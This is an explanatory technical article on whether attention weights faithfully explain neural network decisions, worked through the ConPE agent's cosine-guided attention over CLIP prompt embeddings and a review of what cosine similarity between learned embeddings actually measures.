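# Attention weights as explanations: cosine-guided attention over several representations, and when attention explains a model's decision

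## What attention weights are, and what it takes to explain a decision

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that merges several lists of numbers into one. It multiplies each list by a non-negative number, called that list's attention weight, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. Attention layers are now common in networks that process text, interpret images or control robots. Because the weights are easy to extract, researchers often present them as the reason for what a network did.

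One such network is ConPE, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) presented in *Efficient Policy Adaptation with Contrastive Prompt Ensemble for Embodied Agents*. At every time step, ConPE computes ten representations of its camera image, and an attention layer weights them. The paper shows the weights as a grid, with a column for each representation and a row for each time step. Suppose one column is bright and the other nine are dark while the agent turns left. A viewer might conclude that the representation in the bright column made the agent turn left. Researchers have argued since 2019 over the same inference from highlighted words in text classifiers. Whether the inference is sound depends on what the network does with a weight after computing it, and on what the viewer means by "made".

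### Vectors, embeddings and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 4). An embedding is the vector a network produces to represent an input. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, a toy network might turn a photo of a kitchen into (3, 4), a brighter photo of the same kitchen into (6, 8), and a photo of a garden into (4, −3).

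The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For the two kitchen photographs it is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, and for the first kitchen photograph and the garden it is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0. The dot product grows with the length of the vectors, which is 5 for (3, 4) and 10 for (6, 8). Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The two kitchen photographs have a cosine similarity of 50/(5×10) = 1, and the kitchen and the garden have a similarity of 0. The first kitchen photograph's dot product with itself is 25, half its dot product with the brighter one, but the cosine similarity is 1 in both cases.

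### From scores to weights

Attention in its modern form comes from machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let a network weight the words of the source sentence afresh for each word it translated. The version most networks use today is that of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A query vector $q$ represents what the network is looking for at that point. Each component (each of the vectors that the layer will weight and add) has a key $k_i$, which the layer uses for scoring, and a value $v_i$, which it uses for the sum:

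$$u_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the score, $\alpha_i$ the attention weight, $c$ the output of the layer and $d$ the number of entries in the query. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. (Bahdanau and colleagues computed the scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product; the other two steps are the same.)

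The middle formula is the softmax. It turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three scores keeps their order but raises the top weight to 0.87, so a bright cell in a grid can just mean that the scores were large. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the weights. The weights are therefore relative. With ten components, at least one weight is always 0.1 or more, even if all ten match the query badly.

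### Why a weight is not a contribution

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is only one factor in the term $\alpha_i v_i$ that enters the sum, but many descriptions of attention equate weight with importance. For example, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others.

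The effect is easiest to see in a network that ends in a linear readout, like the classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined. Leaving aside a final squashing function, such a network takes the dot product of $c$ with a learned vector $\theta$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the output splits exactly into one contribution per component:

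$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(\theta \cdot v_i)$$

Take two components and a readout vector $\theta$ = (1, 0):

| Component | Weight | Vector | Readout value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The output is 0.28. Component B supplies about 70 per cent of it with a quarter of A's weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) note in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a component with a large weight can have a small effect if its vector is very short, because it then adds little to the sum. They propose measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This would not help in the table, where the small effect has a different cause. Component A is the longer vector there, and after weighting it is still about eight times as long as B. It makes up most of the sum but hardly changes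 the output, because almost all of its length lies in the second entry, which the readout multiplies by zero.

Contributions can also be negative. If A's readout value were −1.0, its weight of 0.8 would lower the output by 0.8, but the weights would look the same. The formula can split the output into separate contributions only because everything after the sum is linear. If nonlinear layers follow, the effect of one component depends on the others, and there is no single correct way to divide the output among them.

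### Policies and how they learn

For an agent, the output that needs explaining is an action. A policy is the learned function that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for about 0.73. In imitation learning an expert supplies the right actions, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to reproduce them. Choi and colleagues used both: a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO for navigation in simulated homes, and an imitation method called DAgger, in which the expert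 corrects the learner in situations the learner has got itself into, for a robot arm and a simulated car.

The attention layer usually learns along with the policy, from the same reward or expert examples. Neither measures how well the weights inform a person, so training doesn't penalize weights that mislead viewers as long as the actions are good.

### Three questions people put to attention weights

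When people ask attention weights for a reason, they may want to know any of these:

- Which component did the layer draw on?
- Which part of the original input mattered?
- Why did the agent choose this action over another?

The weights come closest to answering the question about components, since they are at least part of the calculation that combines those components. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe importance to the attention layer as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. The table shows that even judging this importance requires both the weight and its vector.

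By the time a vector reaches the attention layer, earlier layers may have mixed information from many parts of the input into it. Bahdanau and colleagues designed their network so that each component holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around one position. In a review that contains "not good", the vector at "good" can already carry the "not", and a heavy weight on it may be due entirely to the neighbouring word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, conclude that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use input saliency methods, most of which follow the whole path from the input words to the output. The problem is greater in ConPE, where each of the ten components represents the entire camera image, so a weight on one of them cannot locate anything in the scene.

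Someone who asks why an agent made a choice wants to know why it chose that option instead of another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A, where a good explanation is that a different route would have been slower. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, takes a rule for such explanations from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Under this rule, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause that is present in the history of P and absent from that of Q. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) write in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that existing methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents often overlook this contrast.

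Attention weights don't show why a model chose one action over another, because all the actions share one set of weights. Suppose a policy scores each action with its own linear readout. Component A has weight 0.8 and a readout value of 1.0 for both turning left and going straight. Component B has weight 0.2, with readout values of 0.5 for left and −0.5 for straight. Turning left scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, going straight scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the agent turns left. Component A has the larger weight and contributes more to the winning score, but the whole difference between the two actions comes from B. The grid of weights is the same whether the viewer wants to know why the agent did not go straight or why it did not stop.

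### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, though people often conflate them. A faithful explanation may look odd or accompany a wrong answer.

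For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't detect this problem, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions can't detect it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

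The network computes attention weights and uses them, which is an obvious reason to think they explain its decisions faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg say such claims should be verified by the same tests as any other explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, than to expect a yes or no.

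How much faithfulness matters depends on the user. Bastings and Filippova note that someone debugging a model needs a faithful explanation, but attention may be good enough for other purposes without being faithful. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) note that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, and by that definition attention can qualify even where it is not faithful. The viewer who concludes that the bright column made the agent turn left is treating attention as a faithful explanation.

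### Correlation, substitution and removal tests

A correlation test checks whether attention weights rank components in the same order as another measure of importance, such as the gradient (the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly). Passing the test would show that the two measures agree, but not that either measures importance correctly.

A substitution test replaces the attention weights with others, such as shuffled or uniform ones, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the output depends on the weights, but this does not show that the component with the largest weight is the reason for the output.

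A removal test removes a component or an input and checks whether the output changes. If removing the most heavily weighted component changes the output more than removing others does, the high weight corresponds to something the output depends on, but that component may not be why the model chose one action over another.

Failures on these tests are hard to interpret. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a low correlation with another measure counts against attention only if that measure is nearly ideal, and Jain and Wallace themselves call gradients insufficient for interpreting a network. Researchers also disagree about what a failed substitution test shows. Jain and Wallace argue that if very different weights give the same output, they explain it equally well, which undermines the original weights as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply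 that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the original weights are the ones the trained network actually computes. Attention can also fail this test through simple arithmetic. If two components are identical vectors, swapping weights of 0.8 and 0.2 between them leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

When Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, they rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, because otherwise the summed vector would shrink in a way that did not occur in training. Rescaling can reverse which weight looks more important. In the table above, removing A and rescaling gives B a weight of 1 and moves the output from 0.28 to 1.0, while removing B moves it only to 0.1, so A looks more important. Without rescaling, removing A lowers the output to 0.20 and removing B lowers it to 0.08, so B looks more important. Bastings and Filippova describe a related problem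 with deleting part of the original input. The output may change because the damaged input resembles nothing in the training data, rather than because the missing part mattered.

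## How cosine similarity guides attention in the ConPE agent

Choi and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University gave ConPE its ten representations so that a policy would keep working when the agent's camera is in a different position or the lights are dimmer than in training. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2023 and posted the full text with appendices online in December 2024.

Robot policies often have trouble when the camera moves slightly, because this changes almost every pixel of the image even though the task stays the same. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trained a robot policy called π0 with the camera in one position. It succeeded in about 65.3% of simulated trials with the camera there, but in only 6.3% after they rotated it by 15°. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot policies in simulation and found large differences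 between them. A changed camera view cut UniVLA's success rate from 95.2% to 4.3%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97.1% to 59.7%. Changes in lighting usually did less harm, though OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. Policies with a second camera on the robot's wrist were generally more robust.

Choi and colleagues use the term domain factor for a property, such as camera position or brightness, that changes what the agent observes without changing the task. Stride length is also a domain factor, because an agent that takes longer steps gets a different sequence of images. A domain is one setting of these properties. The aim is a policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most reward on average over domains:

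$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(o_t))\right]$$

This is the discounted sum of rewards from reinforcement learning, averaged over domains $D$ drawn from a distribution $p(D)$. The policy receives only an observation $o_t$ (the camera image), not the full state $s_t$, and the same state produces different observations in different domains. Choi and colleagues want the policy to work zero-shot, without further training in the new domain.

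### A frozen encoder with learned prompts

ConPE turns images into embeddings with CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network encodes images and the other encodes text. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million captioned images. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs to adjust the networks, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowering it between that image and the other captions in the batch. This is contrastive learning, in which a network learns which items belong together by comparing them with items that don't.

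Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simple but Effective* that CLIP's image encoder is useful for agents too. They froze the encoder's parameters while training the agent and fed its output to a small recurrent network that chose the actions. On a navigation benchmark, their agent, EmbCLIP, found the target object in 47% of test episodes, compared with 28% for the best earlier entry. EmbCLIP became the main baseline for ConPE.

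ConPE also keeps the encoder frozen, but it adds visual prompts, a technique from *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022). A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A visual prompt is a short set of extra vectors added to this sequence. The encoder's attention layers mix them with the patch vectors, which changes the image's embedding. Training adjusts only the prompt and whatever network reads the embedding. Jia and colleagues calculate that adding 50 prompt vectors at the input of an 86-million-parameter encoder increases its parameter count by 0.04%. A variant that inserts new prompt vectors at every layer beat retraining the entire encoder on 20 of 24 image recognition tasks.

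A ConPE prompt consists of eight vectors of 768 numbers each, or 6,144 numbers, so ten prompts contain about 61,000. Each prompt is meant to make the embedding insensitive to one domain factor, so a brightness prompt should give a bright kitchen and a dark one nearly the same embedding. The 2025 survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* covers methods that generate a new prompt for every image, such as ViaPT. ConPE's prompts, by contrast, stay the same after training, and only the attention weights on their embeddings vary from image to image.

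### How a prompt learns to ignore a domain factor

The training data for each domain factor are ten episodes of an expert doing the task. From these, the algorithm forms pairs of images and labels a pair positive if the two embeddings should be alike. Choi and colleagues use three rules for choosing positive pairs:

- The expert took the same action in both images.
- One image is an altered copy of the other. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the alterations are random cropping, colour distortion and blurring.
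- The images come from nearby time steps. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, where they called their method ATC.

An altered copy shows the same scene, so the prompt learns to disregard changes in colour or framing. Two images with the same expert action may show different rooms, so the prompt learns to bring together views that call for the same behaviour.

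Each batch contains one positive pair, number $k$, among several negative ones. If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings in pair $i$, the loss that training reduces is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(c_k)}{\sum_{i \neq k} \exp(c_i)}$$

Suppose the positive pair starts with a similarity of 0.6 and two negative pairs have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The loss is about 0.54. If training changes the three similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the loss falls to about −0.16. It can go below zero because the sum in the denominator leaves out the positive pair. The loss that Choi and colleagues cite as the basis for theirs, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), includes the positive pair in that sum and so can't be negative.

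The published formula also multiplies every exponential by a constant, $1/\lambda$, which cancels out. Choi and colleagues probably meant to divide the cosine by $\lambda$ inside the exponential, as is usual in contrastive learning. Raising a cosine by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by only 1.1 without that division, but by 4.2 with a divisor of 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used when training CLIP.

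### From guidance scores to the agent's state

Once the prompts are ready, ConPE encodes every camera image once without a prompt and once with each prompt. The first pass gives the plain embedding $z_0$, and the others give the prompted embeddings $z_1$ to $z_n$. Small learned networks turn the prompted embeddings into keys $k_1$ to $k_n$. The attention layer then computes

$$g_i = \frac{z_0 \cdot z_i}{\|z_0\|\,\|z_i\|}, \qquad u_i = \frac{z_0 \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\, g_i$$

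$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}, \qquad Z = z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i z_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the guidance score, $u_i$ is the attention score and $\omega_i$ is the attention weight. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the highest score. The policy chooses an action using only $Z$. Without $g_i$ and $\tau$, the weights would be those of ordinary dot-product attention, with the plain embedding as the query.

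The guidance score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of one image with and without a prompt. It is close to 1 when the prompt barely changes the embedding's direction. Choi and colleagues take a high score to mean that the image conforms strongly to the domain factor of that prompt. They use the score to make learning more efficient and the attention weights interpretable. They argue that weights computed directly from the embeddings tend to get stuck in an uninterpretable local optimum (a solution that no small adjustment improves).

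CLIP and the prompts are frozen while the attention layer and the policy learn together, so the guidance scores for a given image are fixed. Training can change the attention weights only through the keys, which determine the learned score $z_0 \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$.

Take three prompts with learned scores of 2, 2 and 1, guidance scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, and a temperature of 1:

| Prompt | Learned score | Guidance score | Attention score | Weight | Weight without guidance |
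|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Guidance breaks the tie between the first two prompts in favour of the one whose embedding is closer to the plain embedding. The third prompt has a higher guidance score than the second but gets a smaller weight, because its learned score is half as large. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would widen the gaps, giving weights of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09.

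Continuing the example, let the plain embedding be (1, 0) and the prompted embeddings be (0.90, 0.44), (0.70, 0.71) and (0.80, 0.60), which match the example's cosine similarities. The state $Z$ is about (1.82, 0.56) with guidance and about (1.80, 0.58) without it. Guidance changes the state much less than it changes the weights, because the three prompted embeddings point in similar directions and the plain embedding is always added with a coefficient of 1. That coefficient equals the sum of the attention weights on the prompted embeddings, but it is not itself an attention weight.

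Because the guidance scores multiply the learned scores, equal guidance scores favour no prompt and only flatten the weights, as a higher temperature would. The formula for the attention score also allows negative learned scores, which reverse the effect of guidance. For example, if two prompts both have learned scores of −2 and their guidance scores are 0.90 and 0.70, the products are −1.8 and −1.4, so the prompt with the lower similarity gets the larger weight.

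### Performance in changed domains

Choi and colleagues tested ConPE in three simulators and listed the domain factors for each in their conference slides. In AI2THOR, an agent moves through homes to find an object or reach a point, and the factors are field of view, stride length, rotation angle and illumination. In egocentric-Metaworld, a robot arm reaches for a target, with or without a wall in the way, and the factors are camera position, gravity, wind speed and illumination. CARLA simulates driving, and its factors are camera position, field of view, weather, time of day and control sensitivity.

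Each policy learned in 4 source domains and was then evaluated in 30 "seen" and 10 "unseen" target domains. The policy had not trained in any of the target domains, and "seen" means only that a domain appeared in the data for the prompts. Choi and colleagues ran each experiment with 3 random seeds and reported the averages.

In object navigation, ConPE succeeded in 96.3% of episodes in the source domains, 83.3% in the seen domains and 79.7% in the unseen ones. EmbCLIP reached 89.3%, 77.6% and 59.0%. The advantage is therefore largest where the domain is least familiar. The results in unseen domains for all the main tasks are as follows, with success rates for the first four rows and total reward for driving:

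| Task | ATC | EmbCLIP | ConPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object navigation | 51.3% | 59.0% | 79.7% |
| Point navigation | 81.9% | 77.4% | 84.3% |
| Reach | 72.0% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Reach past a wall | 4.0% | 49.3% | 67.3% |
| Driving, map 1 | 1,074 | 1,415 | 1,933 |
| Driving, map 2 | 2,200 | 2,401 | 2,513 |

ConPE has the best average in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the task and the method it is compared with. Choi and colleagues measure the lead mainly against EmbCLIP, although ATC did better than EmbCLIP in point navigation and in the plain reaching task. In point navigation, ConPE beat ATC by only 2.4 percentage points, and the spread across seeds was 2.0 points for ConPE and 3.6 for ATC. On the first driving map, reward varied across seeds by 670 for EmbCLIP and 30 for ConPE, so part of ConPE's improvement there is greater consistency. In the seen domains of that map,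 the two methods had nearly equal rewards, at 1,732 and 1,738.

In object navigation, ConPE matched EmbCLIP with less than 60% of the training steps in seen domains and 50% in unseen ones. For ATC, the figures were 50% and 16.7%. These results support the claim that ConPE as a whole learns efficiently, but they don't isolate the effect of the guidance score, because the methods also differ in their encoders or prompts.

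The attention layer can also be added to a policy that has already been trained. Such a policy relies on the embeddings it was trained on, so Choi and colleagues give the plain embedding its own prompt, which picks out features relevant to the task. Adapting the navigation policies this way took 400,000 steps, a tenth of the number needed to train a policy. Success in new domains rose from 80.9% to 84.4% in point navigation, and from 35.6% to 93.2% for a robot arm that opens doors. Without the extra prompt, success in point navigation dropped to 54.2%, far below the original policy's rate.

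### What the prompts and the weighting contribute

Choi and colleagues varied the number of prompts in object navigation. The success rates were:

| Prompts | Source domains | Seen domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 59.2% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| 16 | 91.8% | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| 18 | 98.5% | 83.3% | 79.0% |

Two prompts were enough in the training domains, but the policy needed ten to do well in other domains, and more than ten brought no clear benefit. Choi and colleagues attribute the improvement to more prompts capturing a wider range of domain factors. This doesn't explain why a few prompts did worse than none. EmbCLIP, which has no prompts, reached 77.6% and 59.0% in the seen and unseen domains, respectively. Those scores are well above ConPE's with two or five prompts, even though ConPE's state always includes the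 plain embedding.

A second experiment compared ways of combining the prompts. Two methods merged the prompts themselves into a single prompt before encoding the image, and neither got above 52% in the seen or unseen domains. The other methods encoded the image with each prompt and combined the resulting embeddings, as ConPE does:

| Combination of embeddings | Source domains | Seen domains | Unseen domains |
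|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 88.6% | 79.8% | 65.5% |
| Weighted average | 94.1% | 75.5% | 61.2% |
| ConPE's guided attention | 96.3% | 83.3% | 79.7% |

The uniform average gives every prompt the same weight whatever the image shows. It scores within 3.5 points of ConPE in seen domains but trails it by 14.2 points in unseen domains. The uniform average still beats EmbCLIP by 6.5 points there, and ConPE beats EmbCLIP by 20.7. If the uniform average and EmbCLIP used comparable encoders, roughly a third of ConPE's lead over EmbCLIP comes from having the prompts and the rest from how ConPE combines them.

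The weighted average is the closest the paper comes to testing the guidance score separately. It did slightly worse than the uniform average in both groups of target domains, although its result in unseen domains varied by 12.7 points across seeds. Choosing weights was evidently not enough to improve on equal ones. If the weighted average differs from ConPE only in lacking the guidance score, ConPE's 18.5-point advantage in unseen domains would be good evidence that guidance helps the agent perform.

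## What cosine similarity between learned embeddings measures

ConPE's guidance score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings of one image. Treating a high score as a sign that the image conforms to a domain factor assumes that embeddings with a high cosine have something recognisable in common. Search engines and recommender systems make the same assumption when they use cosine similarity to find similar texts or products. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this assumption can fail. In one common kind of recommender model, the cosines between items can change drastically while every prediction stays the same.

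### Rescaling a model without changing its predictions

The model is a matrix factorisation trained on a table $X$, which has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Each entry records whether the user watched the item. Training produces two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with one row per item and $k$ columns. An item's embedding is its row in $B$. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows in $A$ for the items that user has watched. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings, so the matrix $XAB^\top$ contains all the predictions.

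Training reduces the prediction error plus a penalty on large values, which discourages the model from fitting accidents in the data. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. Steck and colleagues compare two common forms, which can be called the joint and the separate penalty:

$$\text{joint: } \lambda\|AB^\top\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

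Now multiply each column of $A$ by a non-zero number of its own, and divide the matching column of $B$ by the same number. If $D$ is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal, the new matrices are $AD$ and $BD^{-1}$, and

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

The prediction error and the joint penalty depend on $A$ and $B$ only through this product, so neither changes. The cosine between two items $i$ and $j$ does:

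$$\cos(b_i D^{-1},\, b_j D^{-1}) = \frac{\sum_l b_{il}\,b_{jl}/d_l^2}{\sqrt{\sum_l b_{il}^2/d_l^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_l b_{jl}^2/d_l^2}}$$

A small $d_l$ makes column $l$ dominate all three sums, and a large one almost removes it.

In a small example, two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have embeddings (2, 1) and (2, −1). The first user's predicted scores for the two items are 3 and 1, and the second user's are 1 and 3. Every row of the following table gives these four predictions and the same joint penalty. The last column is the separate penalty with $\lambda$ = 1.

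| Change to the items | Item embeddings | User embeddings | Cosine between items | Separate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | 0 | 14.0 |
| First entries × 3 | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (0.67, 1), (0.67, −1) | 0.80 | 22.9 |
| Second entries × 3 | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (2, 0.33), (2, −0.33) | −0.80 | 28.2 |
| First entries × 1.41 | (1.41, 1), (1.41, −1) | (1.41, 1), (1.41, −1) | 0.33 | 12.0 |

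Under the joint penalty, the two items can be similar, unrelated or opposed, depending on where the training algorithm stops. Minimizing the separate penalty leaves only one possible cosine between them. This penalty is lowest in the last row, where the items' and users' entries are equally large. Stretching the items further would add more to the penalty than shrinking the users would remove. The only other embeddings that give the four predictions with a penalty of 12 are rotated or mirrored versions of those in the last row, which have the same cosines.

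A cosine that is unique is not necessarily meaningful. The 0.33 comes from balancing the sizes of two sets of numbers, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether such cosines are the best guide to which items are alike. Modellers also can't simply avoid the joint penalty, because it often gives better predictions on new data. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so "an item is only similar to itself". Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that reasonable choices of $D$ gave very different pictures of which items belonged together.

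Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) generalises the point to any invertible linear transformation of a network's embeddings, which keeps the information in them but can change their cosines.

### Why unrelated inputs can have high cosines

Even when training determines the cosines, they can be misleading if all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, but learned embeddings often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs have high cosines. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy.

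Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that random pairs of words have an average cosine above zero in the language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and close to 1 in its last layer. Ethayarajh points out that if random pairs average 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random pairs before interpreting a cosine.

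A few entries can account for most of the cosine between two vectors. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but they agree only in their first entry. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per entry and found that between one and five entries often dominated it. In GPT-2's last layer, one of the 768 entries supplied 76% of an average cosine of 0.885. In one layer of BERT, removing one entry changed the cosines so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

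The dominating entries often had little effect on how the model behaved. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' word predictions. Many of these entries responded to full stops or to a word's position. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine between the first words of different texts was above 0.99, whatever the words were.

CLIP's embeddings also form a cone. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared every pair of photographs and every pair of captions in a set of 5,000 captioned photographs. The average cosine was 0.47 between photographs and 0.51 between captions, and no pair had a cosine below 0. An image network with random weights gave an average of 0.99, so a cone can form without training.

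*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) confirms the finding for CLIP but shows that its size varies between encoders. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP ViT-B/32, the version that ConPE uses, 0.33 for BLIP2, another model that combines images and text, and only 0.07 for DINOv3, which learned from images alone. A trained image encoder can therefore largely avoid the cone, although the DINOv3 they tested was a convolutional network rather than a transformer. Filus and Pokuciński also found groups of images that were close together in CLIP's embedding space but differed in appearance and content.

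*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) notes that CLIP's anisotropy is also milder than that of many language models. A cone is not always a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that some earlier conclusions depended on unreliable measures of anisotropy, and suggests that concentrating representations in a few directions may help a model generalise.

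### The case for cosine

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from how the model was trained, not from cosine. The recommender model learns from dot products, and its cosines are computed only after training. CLIP's loss contains cosines, which amounts to giving every embedding a length of 1 during training. Stretching one dimension would change those lengths, so dimensions can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because stretching has already changed their directions. Doing so to the embeddings in the table above would leave all four cosines unchanged.

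Bouhsine's argument holds only if there are enough different embeddings. The two items in the table are mirror images, so stretching one dimension and shrinking the other by the right amount would keep both at length 1 while changing their cosine. A third item at (1, 0) would rule this out. Herzog and Wang (2026) worked out the general case in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*. An encoder with $d$ dimensions leaves $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns, and each image supplies one equation because its embedding must have length 1. An encoder with 512 dimensions leaves 131,328 unknowns, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million training images.

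Herzog and Wang needed this result because CLIP's loss compares images only with captions. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) had argued that this makes cosines between images unreliable, since two images can match one caption equally well whether they are close together or far apart. They got better results in image search by first converting the query image into a text embedding. Herzog and Wang answer that training compares each image with many captions. In two dimensions, an image's cosine with one caption leaves two possible positions for the image, one on either side of the caption, and its cosine with a second caption determines which is right. Fixing all the cosines between images and captions therefore also fixes the cosines between images.

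A fixed cosine can still be a poor measure of what two images share. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) found directions in CLIP's embedding space that raise the cosines between images without separating matching pairs from non-matching ones. Removing these directions improved image search. Herzog and Wang also improved image search by keeping only the directions that best distinguish the names of object classes. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this raised the average precision over 13 datasets from 41.6% to 49.0%. But in a test on street scenes with a larger CLIP model, it made images with the same weather or time of day harder to find.

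Herzog and Wang attribute both results to the number of things an image contains. A photo of a cat and a photo of a dog on the same sofa may have a higher cosine than photos of two cats in different rooms. This isn't a mistake, because the sofa is part of both photos. They found the same overlap between classes in SigLIP2, whose training did compare images with images. A high cosine is thus evidence that two images share something, but it doesn't identify what.

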